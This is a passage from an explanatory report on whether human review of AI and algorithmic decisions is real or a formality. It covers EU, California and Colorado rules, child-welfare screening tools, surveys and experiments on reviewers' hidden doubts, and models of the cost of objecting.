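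Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract, even though the lender formally makes that decision.

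California's new rules on automated decisions, which apply from January 1, 2027, work in a similar way. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover technology a business uses to make a significant decision without human involvement. A business is outside the rules as long as a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

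Both tests cover power and knowledge and would catch an employee who signs without looking, but they don't cover how much time reviewers have or what happens to those who disagree. Team A's reviewers could have passed both tests and still left half of the errors they noticed unreported.

### The EU AI Act and automation bias

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding a reviewer does not exempt such a system from the rules. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,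 authority and support.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but McClune says the deadline for most global companies is now December 2027. McClune also complains that nobody says how to provide such oversight or exactly who should do it.

Article 14 also says that reviewers must be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other cognitive bias, although reviewers are probably subject to others.

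They find that the provider has the duty to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but reviewers work for the deployer, which controls the workload and working conditions that can also cause it. A provider could put a warning on every screen and still have no say over a deployer's quota of 400 outputs a day.

Raising awareness is a weak remedy. Training about automation errors reduced errors of commission among the students Skitka studied, but not errors of omission. A warning about over-reliance also doesn't help a reviewer who already doubts the output and approves it to avoid trouble.

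The duty would also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving automation bias usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows. Allegheny's risk scores have this problem.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also requires, with some exceptions, that at least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But adding a second person did not reduce errors in the experiment that tested Skitka's training. The pairs worked together, so separate confirmation might do better if the second person does not simply trust the first.

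Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act about reviewers' intentions, because it regulates conduct rather than motives. They suggest that its large fines still encourage compliance. But the fines would fall mostly on companies, so they affect a reviewer only if they lead the company to change how it treats people who object. The "support" that deployers owe reviewers could include protection from a hostile manager, but the Act doesn't specify this.

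### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further than the EU in asking employers and other organizations to prove that a review was real. Its law covers automated technology "used to materially influence a consequential decision," such as one about a job or a loan. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the governor signed it in May 2026, and the attorney general's office then asked for comments on what "materially influence" should mean.

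Staney quotes the answer from the rules that the attorney general adopted on November 19. The state presumes that a tool's score, rank or recommendation about a person materially influenced a decision if someone at the deciding organization reviewed it before or during the decision. The presumption determines whether the law covers the tool, not whether the organization discriminated or decided wrongly.

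The rules include an example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer has no such evidence.

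An employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker analyzed substantial information other than the AI's output, and had the expertise, authority and time reasonably necessary to do so. This is the only legal test discussed here that includes the time available for review. A company that gave its reviewers 72 seconds for a ten-minute task would have trouble meeting it.

Employers can also point to decisions that went against the AI's output, so they have a reason to want some disagreement. This may make it easier for a recruiter to object, but it could also encourage disagreement for show. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were wrong and an employer had staff reverse 50 at random, they would on average correct two or three errors and spoil 47 or 48 good outputs. The employer would have 50 disagreements to point to, but its decisions would be worse overall.

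### Protection for the person who objects

The Colorado law also lets people who receive an adverse decision ask for a human review, where commercially reasonable. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would bar upper management from steering the reviewers and require the organization to protect them from retaliation. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the original decision or that person's subordinate.

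A less conspicuous clause in the draft, which might matter as much, requires the organization to keep a written justification for every such review, whether the reviewer approves, changes or overrides the output. Sterz and colleagues worried that reviewers might agree with an output to avoid writing an override report, but under this clause they would have to justify agreement too. The draft also requires reasons specific to the evidence, so a reviewer could not paste in a general description of how the tool works.

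Other parts of the draft are closer to the kind of audit Power described. In one example, a store's software refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, but does not re-examine the underlying evidence. The draft also treats a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful. But a careful reviewer who confirms a correct decision has done the job just as well, and most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made worse decisions by doing so.

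The table compares the rules. The row for GDPR includes the regulators' guidelines.

| Rule | Power and authority | Knowledge and evidence | Time to review | Reviewer's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| California's test of human involvement | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Awareness of automation bias, and unspecified "support" |
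| Colorado's adopted test of material influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, since past disagreement counts as evidence |
| Colorado's August draft on requested reviews | Yes | Yes | A 45-day deadline but no minimum | Bars steering by management and retaliation |

The draft's protection would apply only after somebody had contested a decision, so a recruiter reviewing the original ranked list would not have it. Protection from retaliation also addresses only fear, so it would do little for reviewers who think objecting is pointless.

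It is unclear how soon or how strictly Colorado will enforce any of this. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Staney reports that a court has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organizations have 60 days to correct a violation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to the attorney general's plan to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations," because the phrase is undefined and non-binding. The plan may also leave out the most ordinary kind of formality, in which a company gives reviewers too much to do without ever deciding to fake its reviews.

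### What a formality can still do

Even a hurried review can catch gross errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and five of those are so absurd that anyone would notice, such as a drug dose a hundred times too high. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each output will finish in less than three hours and catch those five. They are only a tenth of the errors, but if each would do ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, catching them prevents slightly more than half of the total harm.

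However, software can often catch the same errors. A program can reject any dose above a fixed limit, and it won't get tired. The value of a reviewer's glance therefore depends on how many absurd errors automated checks would miss.

A signature also lets an applicant who loses a benefit demand reasons from a named person, and lets an investigator find out who approved what and when. The records may even show that the review was a formality, since 400 approvals at 72-second intervals are hard to present as careful work. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest monitoring review times, how often reviewers detect seeded errors, and whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

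Being answerable for a decision can also improve it. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with an automated aid than other students. But these students had instruments they could check. Accountability cannot have the same effect on a reviewer who has no time to look at the evidence, and it may lead to more errors if the office holds reviewers accountable for speed.

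These benefits can justify a cursory sign-off as long as nobody gives up a better safeguard because of it. A hospital that has a pharmacist glance at every AI-written prescription may catch a few more bad doses. But if it then turns off the software's dose limits because a person now signs each prescription, its patients could be less safe than before.

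## Do reviewers hold doubts when they approve?

Giving reviewers more time and legal protection may not improve review if they have no doubts to voice. Laboratory experiments on automation bias mostly suggest that people sincerely believe the outputs they accept, but the participants were under no pressure from a manager. Two research teams have studied workers who do have managers, in American child-welfare offices, and their findings differ sharply.

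### Why Allegheny's staff went along with the score

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, where staff had used the screening tool for about five years. Several felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often. Some said they sometimes agreed with a score against their best judgment.

Part of the pressure came from monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden the tool's mandatory recommendations to investigate. Nobody knew of an official limit, but staff sensed that in some months they had gone over one. One worker said that when a screener gets a high score for a mild allegation and asks whether the case really has to go to an investigator, the two of them talk it through, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool."

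The override process gave staff another reason to go along with the tool. They had to write an explanation for each override, which the designers required to make people reflect, but staff found it tedious. The explanations were also meant to serve as feedback on the tool. Staff often heard nothing back or were told why the score was right after all, and some gave up. They had both of the usual reasons to stay silent, because the meetings made them afraid to disagree and the replies convinced them that it was pointless. Staff believed they now disagreed with the tool less than before.

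One supervisor who went along with the score had heard complaints from caseworkers who had to carry out investigations that the supervisor had also thought unnecessary. The supervisor could not easily explain those decisions because caseworkers do not see the score.

This is direct testimony that some reviewers approve what they doubt, but it comes from 13 people in one office and does not show how often they did it. The pressure also did not stop staff from disagreeing with the tool. In its early period, they dismissed about a third of the reports it flagged for mandatory investigation, according to figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues. The doubts were also often about whether to investigate now, rather than about the tool's two-year prediction.

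### Doubts that never reach the log

Allegheny's staff shared their doubts with one another. They worked in an open office, guessed scores before running the tool and talked over the surprising ones. A supervisor recalled conversations about a score of 19 when nothing in the allegations seemed to justify it. Pluralistic ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain why their doubts did not reach management, because they knew that their colleagues had doubts too. However, staff said that they discussed the tool critically less often than they used to.

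Some disagreement affected the data workers entered rather than leading to an override. One worker, who believed the type of allegation affected the score, did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" on the form if that would raise the score unfairly. A lower score can make an override unnecessary, and the log then records the worker as agreeing with the tool.

Something similar may happen in other industries. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) draws on several years of fieldwork in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and reports that employees rarely pass on an AI's output unchanged. If they fix outputs quietly, a count of their objections will understate both how much they doubt the AI and how many errors they catch.

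### Recorded meetings in Colorado

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The meetings covered 207 reports. The county had recently introduced a tool that also scores families from 1 to 20, and randomly chose which teams could see the scores. Those teams discussed each report and reached a view before looking at the score.

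Caseworkers openly disagreed with the tool. One called scores in the middle of the range "useless." When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually explained it away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or left out the current allegation. One team dismissed a report that had scored 19 because the problems were old and the agency had already investigated them.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed after a high score. In one, a team had decided to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. The team reconsidered after seeing a score of 16, because nobody could rule out that the child's cuts came from abuse. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about dismissing an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team alerted colleagues who were already handling another report about the child.

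Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions, but the estimate is imprecise. Based on the published figures, the odds of an investigation could still have been around three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Because the transcripts contain the reasons people gave, they are better evidence that the scores seldom changed anyone's mind.

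The recordings contain only what people said aloud, so they would not show whether a caseworker privately agreed with a high score but did not want to reopen a settled discussion. The caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them. Eiermann and colleagues think it unlikely that this made the caseworkers censor themselves, because they chatted freely about their personal lives. But people can do that and still be careful about what they say about their work.

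### What differed between the two counties

The two offices did similar work with similar tools, but they organized it differently.

| | Allegheny County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A screener recommends and a supervisor decides | A team decides by consensus, and a supervisor may review the decision |
| When staff see the score | Before the screener makes a recommendation | After the team has discussed the report |
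| Effect of a very high score | Dismissing the report requires an override | None is automatic |
| Monitoring of disagreement | Monthly meetings about overrides | None reported |
| Age of the tool | About five years | Newly introduced |
| Researchers' evidence | Observation and interviews | Recordings of meetings |

Douglas County's caseworkers made the decision together, so no one person had to answer for ignoring a score. Allegheny's screeners talked about scores all day, so having colleagues nearby cannot explain the difference.

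The defaults probably mattered more. If a supervisor in Allegheny did nothing about a score of 18, the tool's recommendation stood, whereas a team in Douglas County that did nothing kept its own decision. Equally hesitant people would therefore appear to defer to the tool in Allegheny and resist it in Douglas County.

The order of events also encouraged disagreement, because a team that had just agreed to dismiss a report had to admit a possible mistake to follow a high score. The caseworkers criticized scores that contradicted them, but the researchers never saw them question one that agreed with them. So their readiness to disagree may have had as much to do with defending a decision as with careful review.

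Monitoring is the difference that Allegheny's staff complained about. Only one Colorado team appears to have worried about someone higher up. Its members thought a supervisor might overturn their decision "because of the score." The counties differed in all of these ways at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed. Interviews also let people air grievances they might not raise in a meeting, so researchers might have heard more about pressure if they had interviewed the Colorado caseworkers in private.

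### What surveys of silence measure

Surveys reach far more people than interviews do, but most don't directly measure whether reviewers doubt the outputs they approve. Advisory Board (2024) describes a survey by the union National Nurses United of more than 2,300 nurses and members. Half said their employers used algorithms to determine how ill patients were and how much nursing they needed. Of those, 69 percent said their own assessments differed from the computer's. Disagreement is evidently common, but the figure doesn't show whether the nurses accepted the computer's assessment or corrected it.

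The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses' *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) reports the results of a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and healthcare administrators. Of those who saw mistakes, 53 percent said they confronted the person directly and fully expressed their concerns. Of those who saw broken rules, 47 percent said they did. The questions were about mistakes by colleagues, and AI came up only as a new technology that teams might adopt. A nurse who would not confront a surgeon might have no trouble correcting a computer. The association's co-sponsor, Crucial Learning, sells courses in speaking up, so it benefits from evidence that people stay silent.

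An earlier survey in the same series is slightly more relevant because it concerned people who had received a warning. Becker's ASC's *Safety Tools, Checklists Not Enough to Improve Patient Outcomes* reports that 60 percent of healthcare workers had seen a safety tool, such as a checklist, work. Two thirds nevertheless failed to speak up effectively and solve the problem. But these workers had to confront a colleague over a concern the tool supported, whereas a reviewer of AI outputs has to disagree with the tool.

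HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a survey for Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. In the survey, 28 percent of employees said they had seen AI tools produce outputs that were dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior internally because they feared retaliation, but 90 percent of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

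The survey sampled 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in non-technical jobs who already used AI at work, according to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026). HRreview describes the respondents as British, but Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds* reports that they were from across Europe and North America. Writer has a commercial interest in the results because it sells central control over AI tools and uses the survey to argue that companies need it.

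The published figures don't show what share of the employees who see dangerous errors keep quiet about them. If both percentages refer to all 1,200 employees, 336 had seen a dangerous output and 360 felt unsafe reporting one, but the second group could include all of the first or none of it. The executives may not have been badly mistaken, because if three in ten employees felt unsafe, most did not report feeling that way.

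More importantly, a person can keep quiet about an error without approving it. An employee who notices a dangerous clause in an AI-written contract may delete it and never tell anyone. Writer's survey would count that employee as silent, even though the bad clause went no further. Conversely, a rater might complain openly about the guidelines but still give a high mark to every answer that satisfies them. Surveys about reporting can therefore show that people are afraid to speak up about AI, which makes hidden doubt more plausible, but they don't measure how often people approve outputs they doubt.

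### Choosing not to find out

Reviewers may have no doubts to hide because they have avoided information that would raise any. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people acting as loan officers to decide on real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. According to Rand's *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (2026), the 2,512 participants saw pairs of unemployed applicants. An AI put one applicant's risk of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation and fund only the safer applicant, or override it and fund both. Before deciding, many could also ask for an explanation of the rating, which might reveal that race or gender had affected it.

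The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, while others received a dollar if the borrower repaid. The second group was more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. That difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so these participants were not simply trying to save time.

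Participants had something to lose by looking at the explanation. When it showed that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating, they became 7.4 points more likely to treat the two applicants equally. Their beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for the change. The explanation gave them a moral objection rather than a private doubt about whether the AI was right.

Reviewers could avoid evidence about accuracy for the same reason. A developer with a deadline might leave a test report unopened because they suspect it contains bad news. If someone later asked in confidence whether the code was likely to be wrong, the developer could honestly say they had no particular reason to think so. The answer would look like sincere belief, even though the deadline had helped produce it. Training the developer to read test reports would not remove the motive to avoid them.

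People also pass up useful explanations without any such motive. In a second experiment, Chan showed participants an applicant whom the AI had rated high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was behind the rating, the rating was probably too harsh. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose by 23.7 percent only when Chan walked them through the reasoning. A reviewer may thus have information that could count against an AI's output and not realize that an explanation would help show whether it does.

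### Judgments that people do not recognize as their own

A person can hide a private judgment only if they have one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold the judgments that companies use to train AI models. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better AI response from each of 20 pairs. After some of these choices, Wu showed them the response they had chosen on a new page and asked them to explain why they chose it. Four times per person, Wu secretly showed the response they had rejected instead.

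Participants did not point out the switch in 91 percent of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate."

If raters' preferences are this weak, they may often approve outputs they neither doubt nor believe. They choose because the task requires a choice, and find reasons for it when someone asks.

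But Wu's task made a swap easy to miss. The page showed only one response, so participants had to remember which they had picked, and many of the pairs were probably close calls. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. A screener who had decided to dismiss a report because the father was in jail would be much more likely to notice a swap.

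Some of the silence may also have been hidden doubt. Thirty-nine participants pointed out none of their four swaps, yet nine of them described the switch in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed it at the time and taken it for a technical fault not worth mentioning, or the questionnaire may have made them reinterpret something that had only seemed odd. Wu argues that the distinction doesn't matter for training, because the label is the same either way. It does matter for improving the labels, because raters who noticed the switch need an easy way to say so, while raters who missed it need a different task.

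### How to ask about hidden doubt

Wu's results are a reason to ask reviewers about their doubts when they approve, before they forget or invent reasons. Even then, they may not answer honestly, because approving an output they doubted sounds like negligence. People misreport far less embarrassing things. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites research by Ling and colleagues in which people understated their use of AI in a university survey to look good.

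A list experiment, which Bursztyn and colleagues used in Saudi Arabia, would protect reviewers who answer honestly. An organization randomly divides its reviewers into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked late last week," and reports only how many are true. The second group does the same but also sees a fifth statement, "I approved an output I doubted." If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second group's is 2.1, the fifth statement is true of about 30 percent of reviewers. If only 12 percent of a third group admit it when asked directly, an estimated 18 percent of reviewers hide it even from a survey.

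The method doesn't protect a reviewer for whom all five statements are true, because answering "five" reveals that the sensitive one is true of them. The harmless statements should therefore rarely all be true of the same person. The method also needs many participants. If individual answers have a standard deviation of one, an estimate of 30 percent from two groups of 100 would have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin would still be about nine points.

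A smaller organization could use a coin. Each reviewer tosses one in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65 percent say yes, the coin accounts for 50 points. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30 percent of that half had approved something they doubted. With 200 reviewers, the margin of error is about 13 points. The drawback is that some reviewers who never approved anything they doubted will refuse to say "yes" when the coin lands heads.

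The wording matters as much as the method. The 30 percent would include reviewers who doubted one output in a thousand and reviewers who doubted half of them. It would also include reviewers who thought an output had a 30 percent chance of being wrong and sensibly approved it. A better statement would be "Last week I approved an output that I would have rejected if my manager could not see my decision." This would distinguish reviewers who kept quiet because of their manager from those who deferred because the AI is usually right.

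To find out which errors reviewers had suspected, an organization would have to ask about individual outputs. Schlicker and colleagues collected a confidence rating for every answer in their heart-sound experiment. An organization could similarly ask reviewers, after they approve an output, to estimate the chance that it contains an error, and have an outside researcher keep the answers. Being asked might make reviewers more careful, so the researcher should ask about a random half of the outputs and check whether reviewers object more often in that half.

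### Anonymous and visible verdicts

An experiment could test for hidden doubt without relying on reviewers' self-reports. Researchers would give reviewers the same set of outputs, including known errors, and randomly decide whether each reviewer's verdicts would be anonymous or visible to their manager. Everything else, including the effort needed to object, would stay the same.

If Team A's reviewers held back only because they feared their manager, they would report 40 errors when their verdicts were anonymous and 20 when they were visible. Team B's reviewers would report 20 either way. A difference between the anonymous and visible groups would therefore be strong evidence of hidden doubt. Finding no difference would be evidence against hidden doubt, but it would not show whether reviewers believed the AI, deferred to it for good reasons or had no time to check its output.

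Anonymity could also make reviewers careless, since accountability for accuracy can reduce errors. If anonymous reviewers voiced doubts more readily but paid less attention, the two effects might cancel out. It could help to add a third group of reviewers whose names and verdicts went to an outside assessor who rewarded accuracy and never spoke to the manager.

Nobody seems to have run exactly this test on AI outputs, but Almog came close. In July 2025, he hired 450 American freelancers to identify the objects in 50 blurred images. For each image, the freelancers chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could switch if the two differed. They knew that the AI was right 85 percent of the time. A human-resources specialist would then score them, and a good score could bring more work at double the pay. The specialist saw every freelancer's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds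 of them, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

Workers followed the AI less when the specialist could see whether they did. They switched in 30.5 percent of cases when their switching was private and 26.2 percent when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1 to 76.4 percent. They had been told that only expected accuracy would count, yet they gave up some accuracy to avoid looking dependent on the AI.

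Almog explains this with a simple rule. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's 85 percent. If switching also looks bad, the threshold drops. For a worker who treats the damage to their image as equal to ten percentage points of accuracy, it drops to 75 percent. If that worker is 80 percent sure, they will stick with their own answer even though the AI is more likely to be right.

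These workers hid their agreement with the AI, whereas the hidden-doubt view predicts that people hide disagreement. This does not refute that view, because the specialist had no stake in the AI and the freelancers feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgment. In both Allegheny and Almog's experiment, people did less of what others were tracking. Allegheny staff said they disagreed with the tool less because the analytics team counted their disagreements. In the experiment, workers switched to the AI's answer less often when the specialist could see how often they did so.

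*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people conform to an AI as they do to a group. The 165 participants considered moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some answered on a video call after several people, all working for the researchers, gave the same unusual answer. Others heard that answer from what they believed was an AI, with or without reasons.

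The AI that gave reasons swayed people almost as much as the human group did, and more than the AI that gave none. Venerina and colleagues conclude that conformity to an AI still appears to work differently from conformity to a group. They cite research suggesting that people follow a group partly because they want to be accepted, but defer to an AI because they believe it is objective and better at the task.

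That explanation would support the sincere-belief view for a person alone with an AI. The experiment is weaker evidence about an office, where disagreeing with the AI may also mean disagreeing with whoever bought it. Venerina and colleagues had no such person in their experiment, and neither did Almog. A test in a real workplace would need a manager who had chosen the AI and could see who objected to it.

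## What does objecting cost the reviewer?

Reviewers who approve an output they doubt usually spare themselves some trouble. Allegheny's staff, for example, did not have to write an explanation or add to the month's count of overrides. A simple model shows how much trouble objecting must cause before a reviewer with a serious doubt approves anyway.

### The reviewer's threshold and the organization's

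Suppose a reviewer thinks an output is wrong with probability q. If they approve it and it is wrong, the blame costs them 10 points. Objecting takes effort worth 4 points, and if the output was right after all, they lose another 5 for holding up the work. All of these numbers are invented. Objecting pays only when

10q > 4 + 5(1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 60 percent.

The organization's losses differ from the reviewer's. Suppose it loses 100 points from an undetected error but only 5 from a mistaken objection, because an objection just leads a colleague to take a second look. If q is the probability that the output is wrong, the organization gains from hearing a doubt when 100q exceeds 5(1 − q), which happens when q is above about 5 percent. If it also counted the reviewer's effort as a loss of 4 points, the threshold would be about 9 percent.

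A reviewer who sees a 30 percent chance of error will therefore keep quiet, even though the organization would want to know about the doubt. This reviewer loses 3 points on average by approving and 7.5 by objecting. About 30 of 100 such outputs would be wrong. The organization would lose 3,000 points if the reviewer approved all 100, and 350 if the reviewer objected to them all.

The reviewer withholds the doubt for their own protection, which is not sensible deference. The doubt is worth reporting because an objection only starts a check and does not reverse the output.

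The table shows how the reviewer's threshold moves when one part of the model changes.

| Change | Doubt at which objecting starts to pay |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Objecting takes no effort | 33% |
| Nobody blames reviewers for mistaken objections | 40% |
| Both of these | Any doubt at all |
| Blame for approving an error doubles | 36% |
| Only half of approved errors ever come to light | 90% |

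With these numbers, neither making it easier to object nor forgiving mistaken objections would be enough to make the reviewer report a 30 percent doubt. Doubling the blame for approved errors lowers the threshold for objecting about as much, but it also punishes reviewers who had no doubt and made an honest mistake.

The last row applies wherever errors take a long time to discover. If fewer than 40 percent of approved errors are ever discovered, even a reviewer who is certain that the output is wrong is better off not objecting.

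Many reviewers also care about the result. Suppose that preventing an error is worth 8 points to the reviewer. If every correct objection succeeds, the threshold for objecting falls from 60 to 39 percent. If only one correct objection in four changes anything, the threshold is 53 percent. Ignoring objections therefore discourages them, much as making them more burdensome would.

### When a recommendation raises the stakes

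A judge who releases a defendant and turns out to be wrong may be in more trouble if an algorithm had recommended detention. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyzes how this extra trouble affects decisions.

In their model, a person chooses between a safe action, such as detaining a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing them. Let c₁ be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend. A judge who weighs only these costs will release a defendant if the chance of an offense is no higher than

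c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

Now add an extra loss, Δ, which the judge suffers after releasing a defendant against the algorithm's advice and being proved wrong. When the algorithm recommends detention, the threshold becomes

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

If all three costs are equal, the level of risk above which the judge detains falls from one half to one third. A judge who still puts the risk at 40 percent after taking the algorithm's advice into account would have released the defendant if there were no extra loss, but will now detain them. The recommendation affects this judge both as evidence about the defendant and through the extra loss the judge risks by overriding it.

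The extra loss arises only if the departure proves to be a mistake, so it does not deter a judge who is certain. It has the most effect in hard cases, where people are likely to be wrong whatever they do. By contrast, Allegheny's staff had to fill in the override form even when they were sure.

McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which the damage can be calculated. A person and an algorithm each receive a different number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends the safe action if its number is above one half. The person sees only this recommendation and their own number. If the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, the person and the algorithm are each wrong 25 percent of the time on their own. A person who uses the recommendation purely as information is wrong only 12.5 percent of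 the time.

If the person faces a very large penalty for wrongly rejecting a safe recommendation, the error rate rises to about 19 percent. If the same penalty also applies to wrongly rejecting a risky one, the error rate returns to 25 percent, because the person now copies the algorithm and makes no use of information it lacked.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none. For instance, a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time but never completely certain might face such severe penalties that they always copy an algorithm that is right only 70 percent of the time.

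McLaughlin and Spiess point to audits and lawsuits as one source of this extra loss. A doctor who harms a patient may have to show that the treatment followed accepted practice, which is harder after rejecting a standard recommendation. A hiring manager can more easily explain a disappointing employee if the algorithm also recommended the candidate. They also suggest a psychological source: people may treat the recommended action as a starting point and feel a loss more keenly when they have departed from it. That could affect even a developer who works alone and has no manager to worry about.

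Reviewers are probably penalized less for being too cautious than for being too permissive. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test is unlikely to face a malpractice suit, and a judge who needlessly detains someone may never learn that the detention was unnecessary. Reviewers are therefore likely to find it harder to reject a cautious recommendation than a permissive one.

McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts that judges will release people against advice less often than they would have without the extra loss. Angelova and colleagues found that bail judges overrode recommendations to detain much more often than recommendations to release. This is consistent with the model, because the override rates alone cannot show how often judges would have released people against advice without the extra loss. McLaughlin and Spiess assume the extra loss in their model and do not measure it.

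They suggest that designers could respond by having the algorithm recommend the safe action less often or stay silent in borderline cases. Silence discards some information, but a borderline score contains little, and without a recommendation the person can use their own judgment freely. If silence brings no penalty of its own and the algorithm stays silent in suitable cases, the person and the algorithm together do at least as well as either would alone.

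### When overriding looks clever

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, argues that concern for reputation can have the opposite effect, leading people to override an algorithm too often.

In the model, a worker must predict which of two things will happen, such as whether an investment will pay off. The worker has some private information, and both the worker and the manager can see an algorithm's prediction. Half of all workers are skilled and predict better than the algorithm, while the rest predict worse. Workers know which kind they are, but the manager has to guess from their predictions and the results.

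Ideally, skilled workers would use their own judgment and unskilled ones would copy the algorithm, but Weitzner shows that this cannot last. If only skilled workers ever overrode the algorithm, a single override would prove that a worker was skilled, so every worker would want to override it. Unskilled workers therefore sometimes override it to appear skilled. This is risky because the manager eventually learns the result, and a worker who overrode the algorithm and was wrong looks worse than one who was right.

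In Weitzner's numerical example, unskilled workers are right 55 percent of the time, the algorithm 60 percent and skilled workers 62 percent. If everyone used the algorithm sensibly, predictions would be right 61 percent of the time. Instead, unskilled workers who disagree with the algorithm defer to it in only about 1.5 percent of cases, and overall accuracy is 58.5 percent. This is lower than the algorithm's accuracy alone and almost exactly what the firm would have had without it.

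These workers are misreporting their beliefs. When an unskilled worker in the example disagrees with the algorithm, the worker knows there is a 55 percent chance that the algorithm is right, and so objects to a prediction they privately think is probably correct. In an office like this, a manager should be more suspicious of objections than of approvals.

The bluffing gets worse as the algorithm gets less accurate, because overriding a weaker algorithm is less likely to end in an embarrassing mistake. Skilled workers also disagree with a weaker algorithm more often, which makes an override look more like a sign of skill.

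Weitzner notes that the theory fits the bail judges' poor record with overrides, but grants that some judges may have made mistakes. We can't tell from their decisions whether they were bluffing or overconfident. Almog's experiment is better evidence that concern for reputation can make people rely less on AI, because freelancers followed the AI less when an evaluator could see them doing it.

The theory applies only if some workers are actually better than the algorithm. The evaluator must also see both the algorithm's answer and the worker's, or an override could not impress anyone. Weitzner adds that the decisions should be important and fairly infrequent, since a firm that sees hundreds of results will soon learn who is skilled. The theory is therefore a good fit for someone who forecasts a company's cash flow, but a poor one for a developer who approves dozens of commands a day.

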